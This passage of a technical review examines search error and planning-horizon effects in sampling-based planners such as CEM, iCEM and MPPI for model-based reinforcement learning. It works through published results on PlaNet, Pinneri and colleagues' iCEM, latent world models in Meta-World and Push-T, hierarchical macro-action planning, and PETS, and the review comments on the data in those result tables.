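Hafner and colleagues ran PlaNet's planner on the true simulator for six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated robots. They kept the usual 12-step horizon, ten iterations and 1,000 candidates. The table compares the results with those of PlaNet itself and of D4PG, an algorithm that learns a policy from images over 100,000 episodes and does no planning. The reward is at most 1 per simulator step for 1,000 steps, so the highest possible return is 1,000.

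| Task | Sequence dimension D | CEM with true simulator | CEM with learned model (PlaNet) | D4PG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | 12 | 850 | 821 | 862 |
| Reacher | 24 | 964 | 832 | 967 |
| Cheetah run | 72 | 656 | 662 | 524 |
| Finger spin | 24 | 825 | 700 | 985 |
| Cup catch | 24 | 993 | 930 | 980 |
| Walker walk | 72 | 994 | 951 | 968 |

Because scores cannot exceed 1,000, these results give a rare upper bound on the gap. On the walker and the cup, search error and truncation error together lower the score by at most 6 or 7 points. The walker's results show that 10,000 samples can be enough for nearly perfect behaviour with plans of 72 values, at least when the agent replans after every action and only the start of each plan has to be good.

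On the finger task, where a robot finger spins an object, D4PG scored 160 points more than the planner with perfect dynamics, so the planner fell at least 160 points short of optimal. The shortfall could come from poor search, planning only 24 simulator steps ahead, or holding each action for two steps.

Hafner and colleagues describe the simulator results as an estimated upper bound on performance. That is roughly right for PlaNet's exact settings, although the learned model scored 6 points more on the cheetah, which could be noise. On the other five tasks, this particular search scored between 29 and 132 points less with the learned model than with the simulator. The gap might be different with a perfect search, because the planner could also find the action sequences that the learned model overestimates most.

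### Varying the budget in the simulator

For the cheetah, Hafner and colleagues also varied the planner's settings, again with the true simulator. Returns ranged from 132 to 837. More candidates, more iterations and fewer elites all tended to help. The best setting beat the standard one by 181 points, so on this task PlaNet's planner loses at least about that much even with a perfect model. (The best of many noisy results is probably a little lucky, which would make the true difference smaller.)

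The advantage of fewer elites fits the earlier calculation for a linear slope, where the first iteration moves the mean of a single action value by 2.67σ with 1% elites and 1.755σ with 10%. But fewer elites also make the estimate noisier and the distribution narrow faster.

Planning worked best with a horizon near eight model steps, or 32 simulator steps. Six steps gave poor results, and much longer horizons also hurt, which Hafner and colleagues attribute to the larger search space. That explanation is plausible because the model was exact, so a longer rollout added no prediction error. It also covered more of the future, so a perfect search would usually have gained from it. Going from 8 to 12 steps raises D from 48 to 72, and some of the 181 points may come from that change.

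*Models, Pixels, and Rewards* (Babaeizadeh, Saffar and colleagues, 2020) provides a second set of simulator results, with far fewer candidates. It compared several kinds of learned model and included the true simulator as an "oracle". Its CEM planner also used 12 steps and ten iterations, but only 128 candidates and 12 elites. On three tasks it repeated each action four times, as PlaNet does, so those results are fairly comparable with PlaNet's. The cheetah scored 671, compared with 656 using PlaNet's 1,000 candidates, and the cup scored 957, compared with 993. Cutting the budget to about an eighth therefore lowered these scores little or not at all.

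The reacher, an arm that earns reward only while its hand overlaps the goal, fell from 964 to 85. Babaeizadeh and colleagues suggest the short planning horizon as an explanation, but PlaNet's planner scored 964 with the same horizon. When reward is this sparse, a small batch can easily miss the goal. If 3 in 1,000 random sequences reach the goal, a batch of 1,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one of them, while a batch of 128 has a 32% chance. When no candidate reaches the goal, all the scores are zero and CEM refits to an arbitrary set of elites. Still, the planner runs 250 times per episode, so the drop seems too large to come from the candidate count alone. The oracle's score has no reported spread, and a difference between the two implementations may have contributed.

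With the same planner, a learned model of PlaNet's type averaged 768 on the reacher task, nine times the oracle's score. A learned reward predictor may give partial credit for near misses, which would let CEM improve its plans gradually. If so, the exact reward was harder for CEM to optimize, and results from an exact simulator do not necessarily hold for a learned model.

### One round of sampling or ten

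Hafner and colleagues tested whether iterating helps when planning with learned models rather than the simulator. They trained one PlaNet agent with the usual CEM planner and another that picked the best of 1,000 random action sequences at each step. The CEM agent did better on all six tasks.

This comparison changes three things at once: CEM refines its plans, scores ten times as many sequences, and collects different training data. The extra candidates probably matter least at high dimension. With D = 72 and 1,000 candidates, the estimate from the theory section puts the uniform sample closest to an optimum at the centre of the range within 0.91 times half the range in every coordinate. With 10,000 candidates, this distance only falls to 0.88. At the cart-pole's D = 12 it falls from 0.56 to 0.46, so random shooting with the full budget might have closed part of the gap there.

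Recent systems still use very different numbers of iterations. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) used 15 iterations of 300 candidates in one planning test. For robot navigation it used one iteration of 120 candidates, which earlier work had found sufficient. The navigation planner assumes a straight path and chooses only one action, which it divides among the time steps, so it searches very few dimensions.

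### Restarting from zero

PlaNet does not use warm starts, in order to avoid local optima. A warm-started planner begins with its previous plan, including any mistakes in it. If every small change makes that plan worse, the planner may keep it for the whole episode.

Because PlaNet restarts its search at every planning call, each call has to find a good plan within its own iterations. If the objective rises linearly and equally with each of 72 action values, ten iterations with unlimited samples move the mean of each value by about 2.0 initial standard deviations, enough to get from the centre to the limit of the action range. Three iterations move it by only 0.6. The reset works in PlaNet because each call runs ten iterations. With a warm start, an action would get up to 120 iterations before the agent executed it. The reset may also make the agent switch back and forth between two nearly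 equal plans, since each call chooses from scratch.

### How iCEM saves samples

Pinneri, Sawant and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning*, asked how much of its sample budget CEM needs. Their planner, iCEM, keeps CEM's loop of sampling, scoring and refitting, with several changes meant to make each sample more useful.

The most important change is time-correlated noise. Ordinary CEM draws the action at each step independently, so a push to the left often cancels the push to the right before it. Suppose each action sets a robot's velocity for one step of a 30-step plan. With independent actions of standard deviation σ, the robot's final position has a standard deviation of √30·σ, or about 5.5σ. If every action in a plan equals the first one, the standard deviation is 30σ, and 31% of the candidate plans reach a target 15σ away, compared with about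 0.3% for independent actions.

iCEM lies between these extremes. It draws noise whose power at frequency f is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{f^{\beta}}$$

so that β = 0 gives independent actions and a larger β gives slower, smoother ones. The planner still fits only one mean and one standard deviation per action value. In effect, β is a guess at a good noise covariance that needs no derivatives of the model.

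The right β depends on the task. Pinneri and colleagues used 0.25 for a running half-cheetah, which must switch actions quickly, 2 for a humanoid getting up from the floor, and 3.5 for a robot hand moving a ball. The humanoid's successful action sequences had a spectrum close to β = 1.5 whether the search noise used 2 or 4, so smooth motion seems to suit the task itself. Pinneri and colleagues kept the other new parameters the same across tasks, but choosing β requires some knowledge of the task or tuning.

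iCEM also reuses its elites. Ordinary CEM discards every candidate after refitting, even though the best ones have already cost a rollout. iCEM carries 30% of its elites into the next iteration, and at the next time step it shifts a similar share by one action and adds a random action at the end. Keeping all of them would narrow the distribution too fast, because the old elites resemble each other and would outscore most new samples.

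iCEM shrinks its population by a factor of 1.25 per iteration, because the search needs fewer samples once it has narrowed. With a budget of 300 samples, iCEM can run four iterations if it starts with 100 candidates, while CEM with a constant 100 can run three.

Clipping helps when the best action is at its limit. Standard CEM draws from a Gaussian truncated at the limits, so it almost never samples a limit exactly. iCEM draws from the whole Gaussian and moves values outside the limits to the nearest one. If the mean is 0.8, σ is 0.5 and the upper limit is 1, about a third of the samples become exactly 1.

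Finally, iCEM executes the first action of the best sequence it has scored instead of the first action of the mean sequence. The mean can still be better than any sample because averaging removes jitter, so iCEM adds it to the last batch of samples and scores it with them. Adding the mean in every iteration made performance worse, presumably because the distribution narrowed sooner.

### Return at equal budgets

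Pinneri and colleagues tested the planners with the exact simulator and a horizon of 30 steps. The half-cheetah has six action values per step, so D = 180, and the ball task has 30, so D = 900. The table compares iCEM with standard CEM, which already uses a warm start. Values of 1 or less are success rates, and larger values are returns. The budget is the number of rollouts per planning call.

| Task | iCEM, 100 | CEM, 100 | iCEM, 300 | CEM, 300 | iCEM, 500 | CEM, 500 |
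|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah running | 5,236 | 699 | 7,633 | 3,682 | 8,756 | 5,059 |
| Humanoid stand-up | 368,000 | 155,000 | 411,000 | 163,000 | 416,000 | 164,000 |
| Pick and place | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Door, sparse reward | 0.96 | 0 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Moving a ball | 0.90 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.62 |

Plain CEM and iCEM use the same dynamics, reward and horizon, so the difference in return comes from the search. Plain CEM misses behaviour that the model would have scored correctly and that iCEM finds with the same number of samples. On the half-cheetah, plain CEM's return is 87% below iCEM's at a budget of 100 samples, 52% below at 300 and 42% below at 500. Its shortfall from the optimal return is at least this large, since iCEM may be far from optimal too.

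Both planners had the same budget, so plain CEM could have avoided this loss without scoring more sequences. It uses much of its budget on jittery sequences that make no progress. The sparse door task shows this most clearly. The hand earns no reward until it presses the handle and pulls, and plain CEM never managed this with 500 samples. When the reward also included the distance between hand and handle, both planners succeeded every time with only 100 samples. The door and the hand were the same, so plain CEM failed on the sparse task because the reward didn't guide it toward the handle.

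Pinneri and colleagues claim that iCEM needs 2.7 to 22 times fewer samples and performs 1.2 to 10 times better. The first range is based on how many samples iCEM and the best of three older CEM variants each need to reach 90% of the older variant's result at 4,000 samples. For the half-cheetah, iCEM needs 312 samples and the older variant needs 840. For the sparse door, they need 45 and 985.

The second range averages performance over budgets of up to 1,000 samples. Its top value, 10.3, also comes from the door task with sparse rewards, where the older variants almost always fail at small budgets. Dividing by a success rate near zero produces a large ratio, so the raw success rates are more informative. iCEM's advantage shrinks at larger budgets. On the half-cheetah, iCEM with 500 samples does about as well as the best older variant with 4,000.

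### Which changes matter

Pinneri and colleagues tested each change by adding it alone to standard CEM and by removing it from iCEM. Time-correlated noise consistently had a large effect. Reusing elites and executing the best action had the next largest effects. No single change to CEM matched the full method, although in some environments iCEM did slightly better with one part removed.

Correlated noise and reused elites mattered most in the pick-and-place task, where the arm gets no useful signal until it moves the box. For the humanoid at a budget of 100, any β above 2 helped a great deal. The half-cheetah did worse with correlated noise. Correlated sampling therefore reduces search error only when good action sequences are smooth, and it can make the search worse otherwise.

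Most of the differences shrank as the budget grew, as one would expect if the changes mainly compensate for a small number of samples. However, the choice of β could still matter at larger budgets.

### iCEM inside PlaNet

Pinneri and colleagues then tested iCEM with learned models in their own reimplementation of PlaNet. They compared full CEM, which scores 10,000 candidates over ten iterations, with plain CEM and iCEM, which each score 366 candidates over three iterations. At that budget, iCEM took 0.044 seconds per step, roughly fast enough for real-time control, while full CEM took 0.18 seconds. The table gives the mean return and standard deviation over three training runs with ten test episodes each.

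| Task | iCEM, 366 | Plain CEM, 366 | Full CEM, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah run | 589 ± 49 | 419 ± 11 | 685 ± 19 |
| Cup catch | 938 ± 38 | 668 ± 445 | 963 ± 24 |
| Walker walk | 846 ± 71 | 711 ± 119 | 954 ± 32 |
| Reacher | 926 ± 194 | 783 ± 353 | 694 ± 424 |
| Finger spin | 523 ± 35 | 523 ± 29 | 667 ± 191 |
| Cart-pole swing-up | 772 ± 52 | 762 ± 41 | 800 ± 48 |

Full CEM uses 27 times as many samples as either iCEM or plain CEM. Averaged over the six tasks, full CEM scores 794, iCEM 766 and plain CEM 644, so iCEM recovers about 80% of what plain CEM loses with its smaller budget. Without the reacher, where full CEM did worst, the share falls to about 60%. The evidence is clearest on the cheetah and the walker, the tasks with 72 values per plan. On the cart-pole, which has 12 values per plan, plain CEM loses less than 40 points with the smaller budget.

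These results are weaker evidence about search error than the simulator tests, because each planner collected the data for its own world model. That probably matters most for the cup task, where the agent gets no reward until it catches the ball. Plain CEM's scores vary widely on that task, which suggests that some runs learned to catch the ball and others did not.

The planners also differ in ways not described above. iCEM warm-starts each call, while the two plain versions restart from zero, as in the original PlaNet, and restarting is a serious handicap with only three iterations. On four of the six tasks, iCEM also starts with a standard deviation of 0.5, while plain CEM always uses 1.

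Results from three training runs can vary a lot by chance. In an earlier preprint, Pinneri and colleagues reported 361 for full CEM on the finger task, compared with 667 in the published version. In the preprint, all three planners executed their best sampled action, while in the published version full and low-budget CEM executed the mean. This change may explain some of the 306-point difference, but the difference is larger than the gap between iCEM and plain CEM on any task in the table. The two equal results for the finger task match to two decimal places (523.43), which might be a coincidence or a copying error.

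iCEM's lead is smaller here than in the simulator tests. PlaNet plans over 12 model steps instead of 30, which leaves fewer values to search. Because it repeats each action, even its independent noise is also partly correlated in time.

### When the curve goes flat

Increasing the sample budget until the return stops rising can still leave a planner far below the achievable return. In the humanoid tests, standard CEM scored 155,000 with 100 samples, 163,000 with 300 and 164,000 with 500. The last increase gained less than 1%, and the results hardly varied between runs, but iCEM scored 368,000 with 100 samples in the same simulator.

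Pinneri and colleagues note that planners on this task easily get stuck in a sitting posture. Standing up takes a coordinated movement, and the partial versions that random sampling finds may score worse than staying seated. In that case, more samples of the same kind slightly improve the sitting plan but don't find a way to stand up. One of the older CEM variants did escape the sitting posture, scoring about 379,000 with 372 samples, so the way the standard version samples and restarts is as much an obstacle as CEM itself.

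The number of iterations can be misleading in the same way. *Cross-Entropy Optimization of Physically Grounded Task and Motion Plans* (2025) used CEM to choose the parameters of robot plans, such as picking up and placing an object, and scored them in simulation. The cost usually settled to within 1% in 5 to 10 iterations. But when the first iterations contained few workable plans, one way of doing the task could be overrepresented among them by chance, and CEM moved towards it even if another way cost less.

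Comparing CEM with a planner that searches differently is a better check. *CEM-GD* (2021) combined CEM with gradient descent on the action sequence and compared it with plain CEM on four tasks. On a cart-pole task and a pushing task, plain CEM stopped improving at around 500 samples, and the combined planner reached a similar level with 50. This makes a large remaining search error less likely on those two tasks, though both planners could have reached the same local optimum. On the half-cheetah and humanoid tasks, the combined planner with 50 samples beat plain CEM with 5,000, so plain CEM still had room to improve at 5,000 samples. These sample counts leave out the computation for the gradients.

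## Planning horizon: tests with an exact simulator and a learned model

Drawing more samples cannot fix a plan whose score covers too few future steps. A longer planning horizon H covers more steps, but it also increases the sequence dimension D and lets a learned model's errors build up for longer. PlaNet's planner did best at about eight steps even with an exact simulator, which suggests that the larger search can hurt performance by itself. Planners that aim at a goal image usually lack a terminal value like TD-MPC's, and the distance they use to score progress can be a poor guide when the goal is far away.

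### A target beyond the end of the rollout

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) varies the horizon and the distance to the target separately on sixteen tasks from Meta-World, a simulator in which a robot arm opens drawers, turns dials and pushes objects. The main world model predicts the features of V-JEPA 2.1, a frozen pretrained video network. Each control step has two actions with four values each, so a five-step plan has D = 40. The CEM planner draws 100 candidates, refits to ten elites, runs three iterations from a warm start, and replans after every control step.

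The target is a state from an expert's demonstration of the same episode. At every planning call, the planner finds the demonstrated state closest to the current one and uses the state L steps later as the target. A candidate's score is the smallest distance between the target and any of the five predicted states. Raising L therefore moves the target farther away without changing the horizon, the budget or D.

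With the real simulator instead of the learned model, the planner succeeded in 92% of episodes when the target was five steps away (L = 5) and in 41% when it was twenty steps away (L = 20). Of the 320 episodes, 165 failed at L = 20 but succeeded at L = 5, and none did the reverse. Since the predictions were exact and the search size was the same, most of the drop is probably truncation error. The planner scores only five steps, and this score is an unreliable measure of whether those steps lead to a state twenty steps away.

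The learned model reached 76% at L = 5 and 40% at L = 20, so perfect predictions gained 16 points for near targets and almost nothing for far ones. The near-tie at L = 20 doesn't isolate the effect of prediction accuracy, because the two planners also measure distance differently. The simulator planner compares the positions of the hand and the object and the opening of the gripper, while the learned-model planner compares image features.

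### Why distant targets mislead the score

Scoring plans by their distance to the goal penalises detours. Suppose a cup has to move 10 cm to the right, and the gripper starts 5 cm to the right of the cup. The starting distance to the goal, measured over gripper and cup together, is √(5² + 10²) = 11.2 cm. A plan that moves the empty gripper straight to its final position lowers this to 10 cm, while a plan that first moves the gripper back to the cup raises it to √(10² + 10²) = 14.1 cm. If the rollout ends there, the planner picks the first plan and the cup stays where it is. A rollout long enough to include the grasp and the carry would give the second plan a distance of 0.

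Candidate plans also score nearly the same when the target is distant. If the hand moves 1 cm per step, a five-step plan heading 30 degrees off course gets no closer than about 2.5 cm to a target 5 cm away, while a straight plan reaches it. With the target 20 cm away, the same two plans end 15.9 and 15 cm from it. Alrasheed and colleagues measured the spread in scores over random candidates as the mean score minus the best, divided by the mean. For V-JEPA 2.1, this spread fell from 0.40 at L = 5 to 0.07 at L = 20.

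CEM uses only the order of the scores, so shrinking all the differences equally would not change its elites. But when the differences are small, prediction errors can reorder the candidates. MPPI at a fixed temperature has a further problem, because it gives nearly equal weights to candidates with nearly equal scores. The simulator's scores contain no prediction errors, so its drop to 41% presumably happens because the scores rank the candidates in the wrong order, as with the cup.

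A ranking test supports this without any search. Alrasheed and colleagues placed the expert's next five control steps among 100 random sequences and counted how many of the random sequences the learned model scored better than the expert's. On four tasks with doors and drawers, an average of 0.5% scored better at L = 5, 5% at L = 10 and 33% at L = 20. For closing a drawer, the figure was 75% at L = 20, which is worse than chance. A stronger search would only find more of the sequences that outscore the expert's.

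When the rollout was twenty steps long, no random sequence scored better than the expert's at L = 20. But random sequences are easy to beat. About 25% of slightly perturbed copies of the expert's actions, which resemble what CEM draws in its last iterations, still scored better than the originals, though some of these copies may have been just as good.

### Larger predictors, longer training and more samples

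Alrasheed and colleagues define the plannable range as the largest tested L at which, on average, at most 10% of random sequences beat the expert's. With a five-step rollout, the plannable range was ten control steps, while the expert takes 16 to 53 steps to complete the tasks.

A predictor with 81 times as many parameters predicted better but had the same range. The tests included no distances between ten and twenty steps, so they would have missed a modest gain. Training on longer rollouts increased the range at first. A predictor trained to predict one step ahead had a range of five steps, and one trained on its own predictions over five steps had a range of ten. Training over ten or twenty steps did not increase the range further.

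Alrasheed and colleagues also gave CEM ten times as many candidates and elites on three tasks where it always failed. It succeeded in none of 60 episodes with either budget. They take this as consistent with a limit in the scoring, and the ranking test supports the same explanation. The result is weak evidence about search, because the larger search ran the same three iterations from the same starting distribution. On the shared linear slope from the theory section, three iterations at D = 40 move each mean by about 0.8 standard deviations even with unlimited candidates. More iterations or several scattered starting points would have been a stronger test.

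### Longer rollouts and nearer subgoals

Bringing the target within the rollout produced the larger gains. In the next comparison, the planner receives either a picture of the completed task or a series of subgoals from the expert's demonstration. "Model steps" are the number of candidates multiplied by the number of iterations and the number of rollout steps in one planning call. In pure imagination, the planner receives only the first observation and continues from its own predicted states.

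| Rollout | Target | New observations | D | Model steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | Final image | None (pure imagination) | 40 | 1,500 | 23% |
| 5 steps | Final image | Every step | 40 | 1,500 | 30% |
| 30 steps | Final image | Every step | 240 | 1,530 | 47% |
| 30 steps | Final image | Every step | 240 | 9,000 | 52% |
| 5 steps | Subgoals 5 steps ahead | Every step | 40 | 1,500 | 76% |

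At equal computation, the thirty-step planner can evaluate only 17 candidates per iteration. It refits 240 means and 240 standard deviations to the best two, which is a very poor search by the theory's standards. It still beat the five-step planner by 16 points. Restoring all 100 candidates, at six times the computation, added another 5 points. On these tasks, lengthening the rollout sixfold was therefore worth about three times as much as enlarging the search sixfold. The gain was smaller when the goal image came from a different reset, with the objects possibly in other places. In that case, the thirty-step rollout with the full search raised success only from 25% to 32%.

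The 76% success rate isn't comparable with the other results, because the subgoals contain the expert's route. It does show that the five-step search and the learned model are good enough when the next target is near. In earlier tests, an untrained predictor with the same subgoals succeeded in 0.8% of episodes, so the planner needs the learned dynamics as well as the route.

Search error becomes visible once the rollout reaches the target. On eight of the tasks, with targets twenty steps ahead, a twenty-step rollout (D = 160) gave these results:

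| Predictions | 5-step rollout, 100 candidates | 20-step rollout, 25 candidates | 20-step rollout, 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model | 17% | 29% | 37% |
| Exact simulator | 4% | 46% | 55% |

The first two columns use equal computation, and the third uses four times as much. With the learned model, success at opening a drawer fell from 100% to 75% with a longer rollout and only 25 candidates. It returned to 100% with the full search, so too few samples caused the drop.

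With the exact simulator and the full search, the planner still failed in 45% of episodes, even though a nearly perfect plan exists at the start of each one. The demonstration begins in the same state, so replaying the expert's next twenty control steps would bring the distance to about zero. The planner therefore probably missed plans that score much better than the ones it chose, but Alrasheed and colleagues do not report the plans' scores, and some failures may have begun later, after the arm drifted from the demonstration.

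### Searching over macro-actions

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that generates its own subgoals. An encoder network compresses the actions between two moments into a short vector, called a macro-action. A second world model predicts the latent state at the end of each macro-action in a single step. The planner first searches for a sequence of macro-actions whose predicted final state is close to the goal. The first predicted state in that sequence becomes the subgoal, and a second search finds the ordinary actions that lead there.

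On a real Franka robot arm, the upper search chooses two macro-actions of four values each, or 8 numbers, and the lower search chooses two ordinary actions. The single-level planner chooses six actions of seven values each, or 42 numbers. A macro-action also replaces many model steps with one, so errors build up over fewer steps. For predictions more than 1.5 seconds ahead, the upper model was more accurate than repeated steps of the lower model.

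The table gives success rates and the number of model steps in one planning call at the start of an episode. The steps are summed over both levels, with one update per call counted for MPPI.

| Task | Planner | Single-level success | Hierarchical success | Single-level model steps | Hierarchical model steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franka, moving a cup | CEM | 0% | 70% | 216,000 | 98,000 |
| Franka, moving a box | CEM | 0% | 60% | 216,000 | 98,000 |
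| Push-T, goal 50 steps away | CEM | 55% | 78% | 360,000 | 330,000 |
| Push-T, goal 75 steps away | CEM | 17% | 61% | 300,000 | 240,000 |
| Maze, medium distance | MPPI | 84% | 95% | 50,000 | 75,000 |
| Maze, long distance | MPPI | 44% | 83% | 62,500 | 198,000 |

These comparisons did not hold computation fixed. In Push-T, the upper model has three times as many parameters as the lower one, so the hierarchical planner may have used more computation despite taking fewer steps. In the long maze, the hierarchical planner took over three times as many steps as the single-level planner. Zhang and colleagues base their claim of up to three times less planning computation on a separate sweep over the planners' settings, where they compared success with planning time. In Push-T at 50 steps, the hierarchical planner kept its lead when the single-level planner could score up to 48,000 sequences per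 call. But the settings listed for the Push-T sweep don't include the single-level planner's horizon, and a different horizon might have improved that planner's performance.

Network size does not explain the hierarchical system's gain. In Push-T at 50 steps, the hierarchical system scored 78% with 94 million parameters, while a single-level model scored 35% with 98 million and a smaller single-level model scored 55%. In the long maze, the gain could be 20 points or 39, because the score for a single-level model of the original size is 63% in this comparison but 44% in the main results.

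In the maze, Zhang and colleagues enlarged the search by replacing each eight-value macro-action with the original actions joined end to end, which makes 20 values if each macro-action covers ten two-value actions. Success fell from 95% to 52% at medium distance and from 83% to 37% at long distance. Both versions plan at two levels, so compressing the actions seems to matter in itself, although each version needed its own trained model.

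Subgoals supplied by hand separate the score from the predictions on the Franka arm. When a person added one image of the gripper at the object, the single-level planner went from 0% to 80% for both the cup and the box. Its model could predict the necessary movements all along. Without the extra image, moving straight towards the final picture scored better than reaching for the object first. (The success rates rest on ten start and goal pairs per object, each tried five times with nearly identical outcomes, so they are less certain than 50 trials would suggest.)

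A hierarchy can also make planning worse. In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) added an upper level to a frozen LeWorldModel and tested it on Push-T goals 50 steps away. Success fell from 53% to 39%. It rose to 73% when the subgoals were true future states from the demonstrations, so the lower planner could follow good subgoals, but the upper search was not producing them.

Caselli and colleagues then compared the upper model's predictions with the demonstrated states in a two-stage plan. Macro-actions from real demonstrations gave squared errors of 0.081 at the first stage and 0.216 at the second, while those chosen by CEM gave 0.347 and 0.011. CEM had found vectors that the model predicted would lead almost exactly to the final demonstrated state, but through an intermediate state far from the demonstrated one. This is ranking error, and a stronger search could make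 it worse.

Restricting the search to macro-actions near those in the training data raised success to 49%. Computing the subgoals once and following them in order raised it further, to 64%. Zhang and colleagues use a looser restriction, clipping each value of a macro-action to the range common in training. This may be one reason their hierarchy worked without further fixes.

### Where a longer horizon does not help

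In single-level tests, Caselli and colleagues lengthened LeWorldModel's rollout while keeping CEM at 300 candidates and 30 iterations, so computation rose with the horizon. Their results contradict the idea that a rollout should simply reach the goal.

| Push-T goal | 5 model steps (D = 50) | 10 model steps (D = 100) | 15 model steps (D = 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps away | 52.7% | 22.0% | – |
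| 75 steps away | 18.0% | 10.7% | 3.3% |

Each model step covers five environment steps, so ten model steps are exactly enough to reach the nearer goal and fifteen to reach the farther one. The larger search and the accumulated prediction errors could both explain the decline, and only a run with exact dynamics would separate them. The way plans are scored may also contribute. LeWorldModel's planner scores only the last predicted state, whereas Alrasheed and colleagues' planner scores the predicted state closest to the goal, so it doesn't penalize a plan that arrives early and then drifts away.

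Gao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *IMWM*, ran LeWorldModel's planner with exact dynamics and the same scoring and sample budget. Success rose from 66% to 77% on a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. On TwoRoom, where a point has to reach a goal in a two-room arena with one door, success fell from 88% to 86%. In 127 of the 139 failed cube episodes and 86 of the 87 failed TwoRoom episodes, no candidate in either of the two logged planning calls reached the goal. They conclude that the search was the bottleneck.

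That conclusion may be too strong, because the scores of earlier candidates determine where CEM samples later ones. When a logged call contained successful candidates, they made up about 93 to 95% of the batch, so the batches had probably converged. A batch without successes could then mean that CEM never sampled a good sequence, or that it sampled one and discarded it because of its score.

Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, found that LeWorldModel's released weights reach 84% of TwoRoom goals 25 steps away, which is the length of the planner's rollout, but 14% of goals 100 steps away, even with three times as many steps to get there. In a follow-up, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), Singh found that the latent distance used to score plans stops rising at a true distance of about 80 units and falls slightly beyond 120, so a plan that moves away from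 a distant goal can improve its score.

Singh then replaced the latent distance with a small network's estimate of how many steps separate two images. Success on the distant goals rose from 26% to 98% for Singh's own retrained model, with the world model, candidates, iterations and horizon unchanged. Success on the nearer goals rose from 94% to 98%, which could be due to chance. Gao and colleagues' 88% on TwoRoom resembles the results for near goals, so the two studies may describe different conditions, with the search limiting success when the goal is within the rollout's reach and the score limiting it when the goal is farther away.

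*World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (2026) reports a similar increase with a learned estimate of the time to the goal. At a fixed limit of 50 actions, success rose from 1.7% to 97.5%, but it was 0% when the same estimator was trained on shuffled labels.

These learned estimates do not always work. On LeWorldModel's released weights, Singh's learned estimate reached 34%, while the distance between decoded positions reached 70%. The learned estimate depends on accurate predictions, and that model's predictions drift further from real images. In Meta-World, plain feature distance did at least as well as the learned scores Alrasheed and colleagues tried.

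## Comparisons of whole agents: PETS, TD-MPC and TD-MPC2

Much of the published evidence on sampling planners comes from training one agent with each planner and comparing the agents' returns. These comparisons use realistic learned models and cover many tasks, but they measure search error poorly because the planner also collects the training data, which changes the world model.

Suppose agent A has a weak planner and agent B a strong one, and after training someone tests each planner with each model.

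| | Model trained on A's data | Model trained on B's data |
|---|---|---|
| Weak planner | 400 | 620 |
| Strong planner | 450 | 700 |

Comparing the two agents gives only their scores, 400 and 700. Stronger search accounts for 50 points of the 300-point difference when measured with A's model and 80 when measured with B's. Better training data accounts for the rest.

Online training can also make a model's errors in ranking action sequences harder to detect. When a strong planner finds sequences that the model overestimates, the agent executes them, and the worse-than-predicted outcomes enter the training data. Training on these outcomes corrects some of the errors that a strong search would exploit. This correction doesn't happen when a model learns from a fixed dataset.

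Learning can contribute a lot to an agent's performance. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) studied MuZero, an agent that plans by tree search, and found that planning was most useful during learning. MuZero uses neither CEM nor MPPI, so learning may contribute more or less in the agents below.

### How PETS scores a candidate

PETS trains five networks, each on its own random resample of the agent's experience. Each network outputs a mean and a variance for the next state instead of a single prediction. To score a candidate, the planner makes 20 copies of the current state, called particles, and assigns each to one of the networks. At every step it draws each particle's next state from the distribution that its network predicts. The score is the average return over the particles:

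$$\hat J(\mathbf a)=\frac1P\sum_{p=1}^{P}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}r\bigl(s_t^{(p)},a_t\bigr),\qquad P=20$$

In one version a particle keeps its network for the whole rollout, and in another it switches at random at every step.

Averaging limits the effect of one network's error. Suppose a sequence's true value is 20, and four networks predict 20 but the fifth predicts 100. The average is 36, so the planner prefers a sequence for which all five predict 40. A planner that used only the fifth network would have chosen the first sequence. Averaging doesn't help when all five networks make the same mistake, which is most likely far from the training data.

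The scores are also noisy. Among 500 equally good candidates, the luckiest one's score is about three standard errors too high. With 20 particles, that is about 0.7 times the standard deviation of a single particle's return, so some candidates become elites by luck.

Chua and colleagues compared several kinds of model within this agent. The ensemble of probabilistic networks performed best on every task except cart-pole, and a single deterministic network performed worst. The method of propagating uncertainty through the rollout made only a small difference. On these tasks, improving the model raised returns considerably without a better search algorithm, although the agent also collected different training data with each model.

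They also found that the probabilistic models tolerate a horizon that is too long, while deterministic ones do badly. They attribute this to the particles spreading out over time, which reduces the influence of later actions on the average return. A longer horizon still increases the sequence dimension D, but the added values hardly affect the ranking, so the search becomes only slightly harder. With a deterministic model, the late predictions are just as unreliable, but they still affect which candidates become elites.

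### CEM against random shooting

Chua and colleagues expected guided sampling to matter more as the number of state or action values grows. They mention tests on various tasks but give a result only for the half-cheetah, where CEM did significantly better than random shooting. Both methods used 2,500 samples, which CEM divided into five iterations of 500.

This comparison is better controlled than PlaNet's, where CEM scored ten times as many sequences as random shooting and each planner trained its own model. Here both planners had the same budget and used the exact simulator, so the difference in their results comes from the search. That difference is a lower bound on how far random shooting falls short of the optimal plan, but it doesn't show how far CEM does.

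*Exploring Model-based Planning with Policy Networks* (Wang and Ba, 2019) reports results for whole agents on more tasks. The table below gives the mean and spread of returns over four runs, near the end of training. d is the number of action values per step, and the half-cheetah is the version that Chua and colleagues used. POPLIN-A and POPLIN-P are Wang and Ba's own planners, and both use a learned policy.

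| Task | d | Random shooting | PETS (CEM) | POPLIN-A | POPLIN-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 1 | 201 ± 0 | 200 ± 5 | 201 ± 1 | 201 ± 0 |
| Pendulum | 1 | 161 ± 12 | 156 ± 79 | 178 ± 19 | 168 ± 46 |
| Acrobot | 1 | −13 ± 14 | −18 ± 46 | 21 ± 20 | 23 ± 27 |
| Hopper | 3 | −2,492 ± 35 | 115 ± 621 | 203 ± 963 | 2,055 ± 614 |
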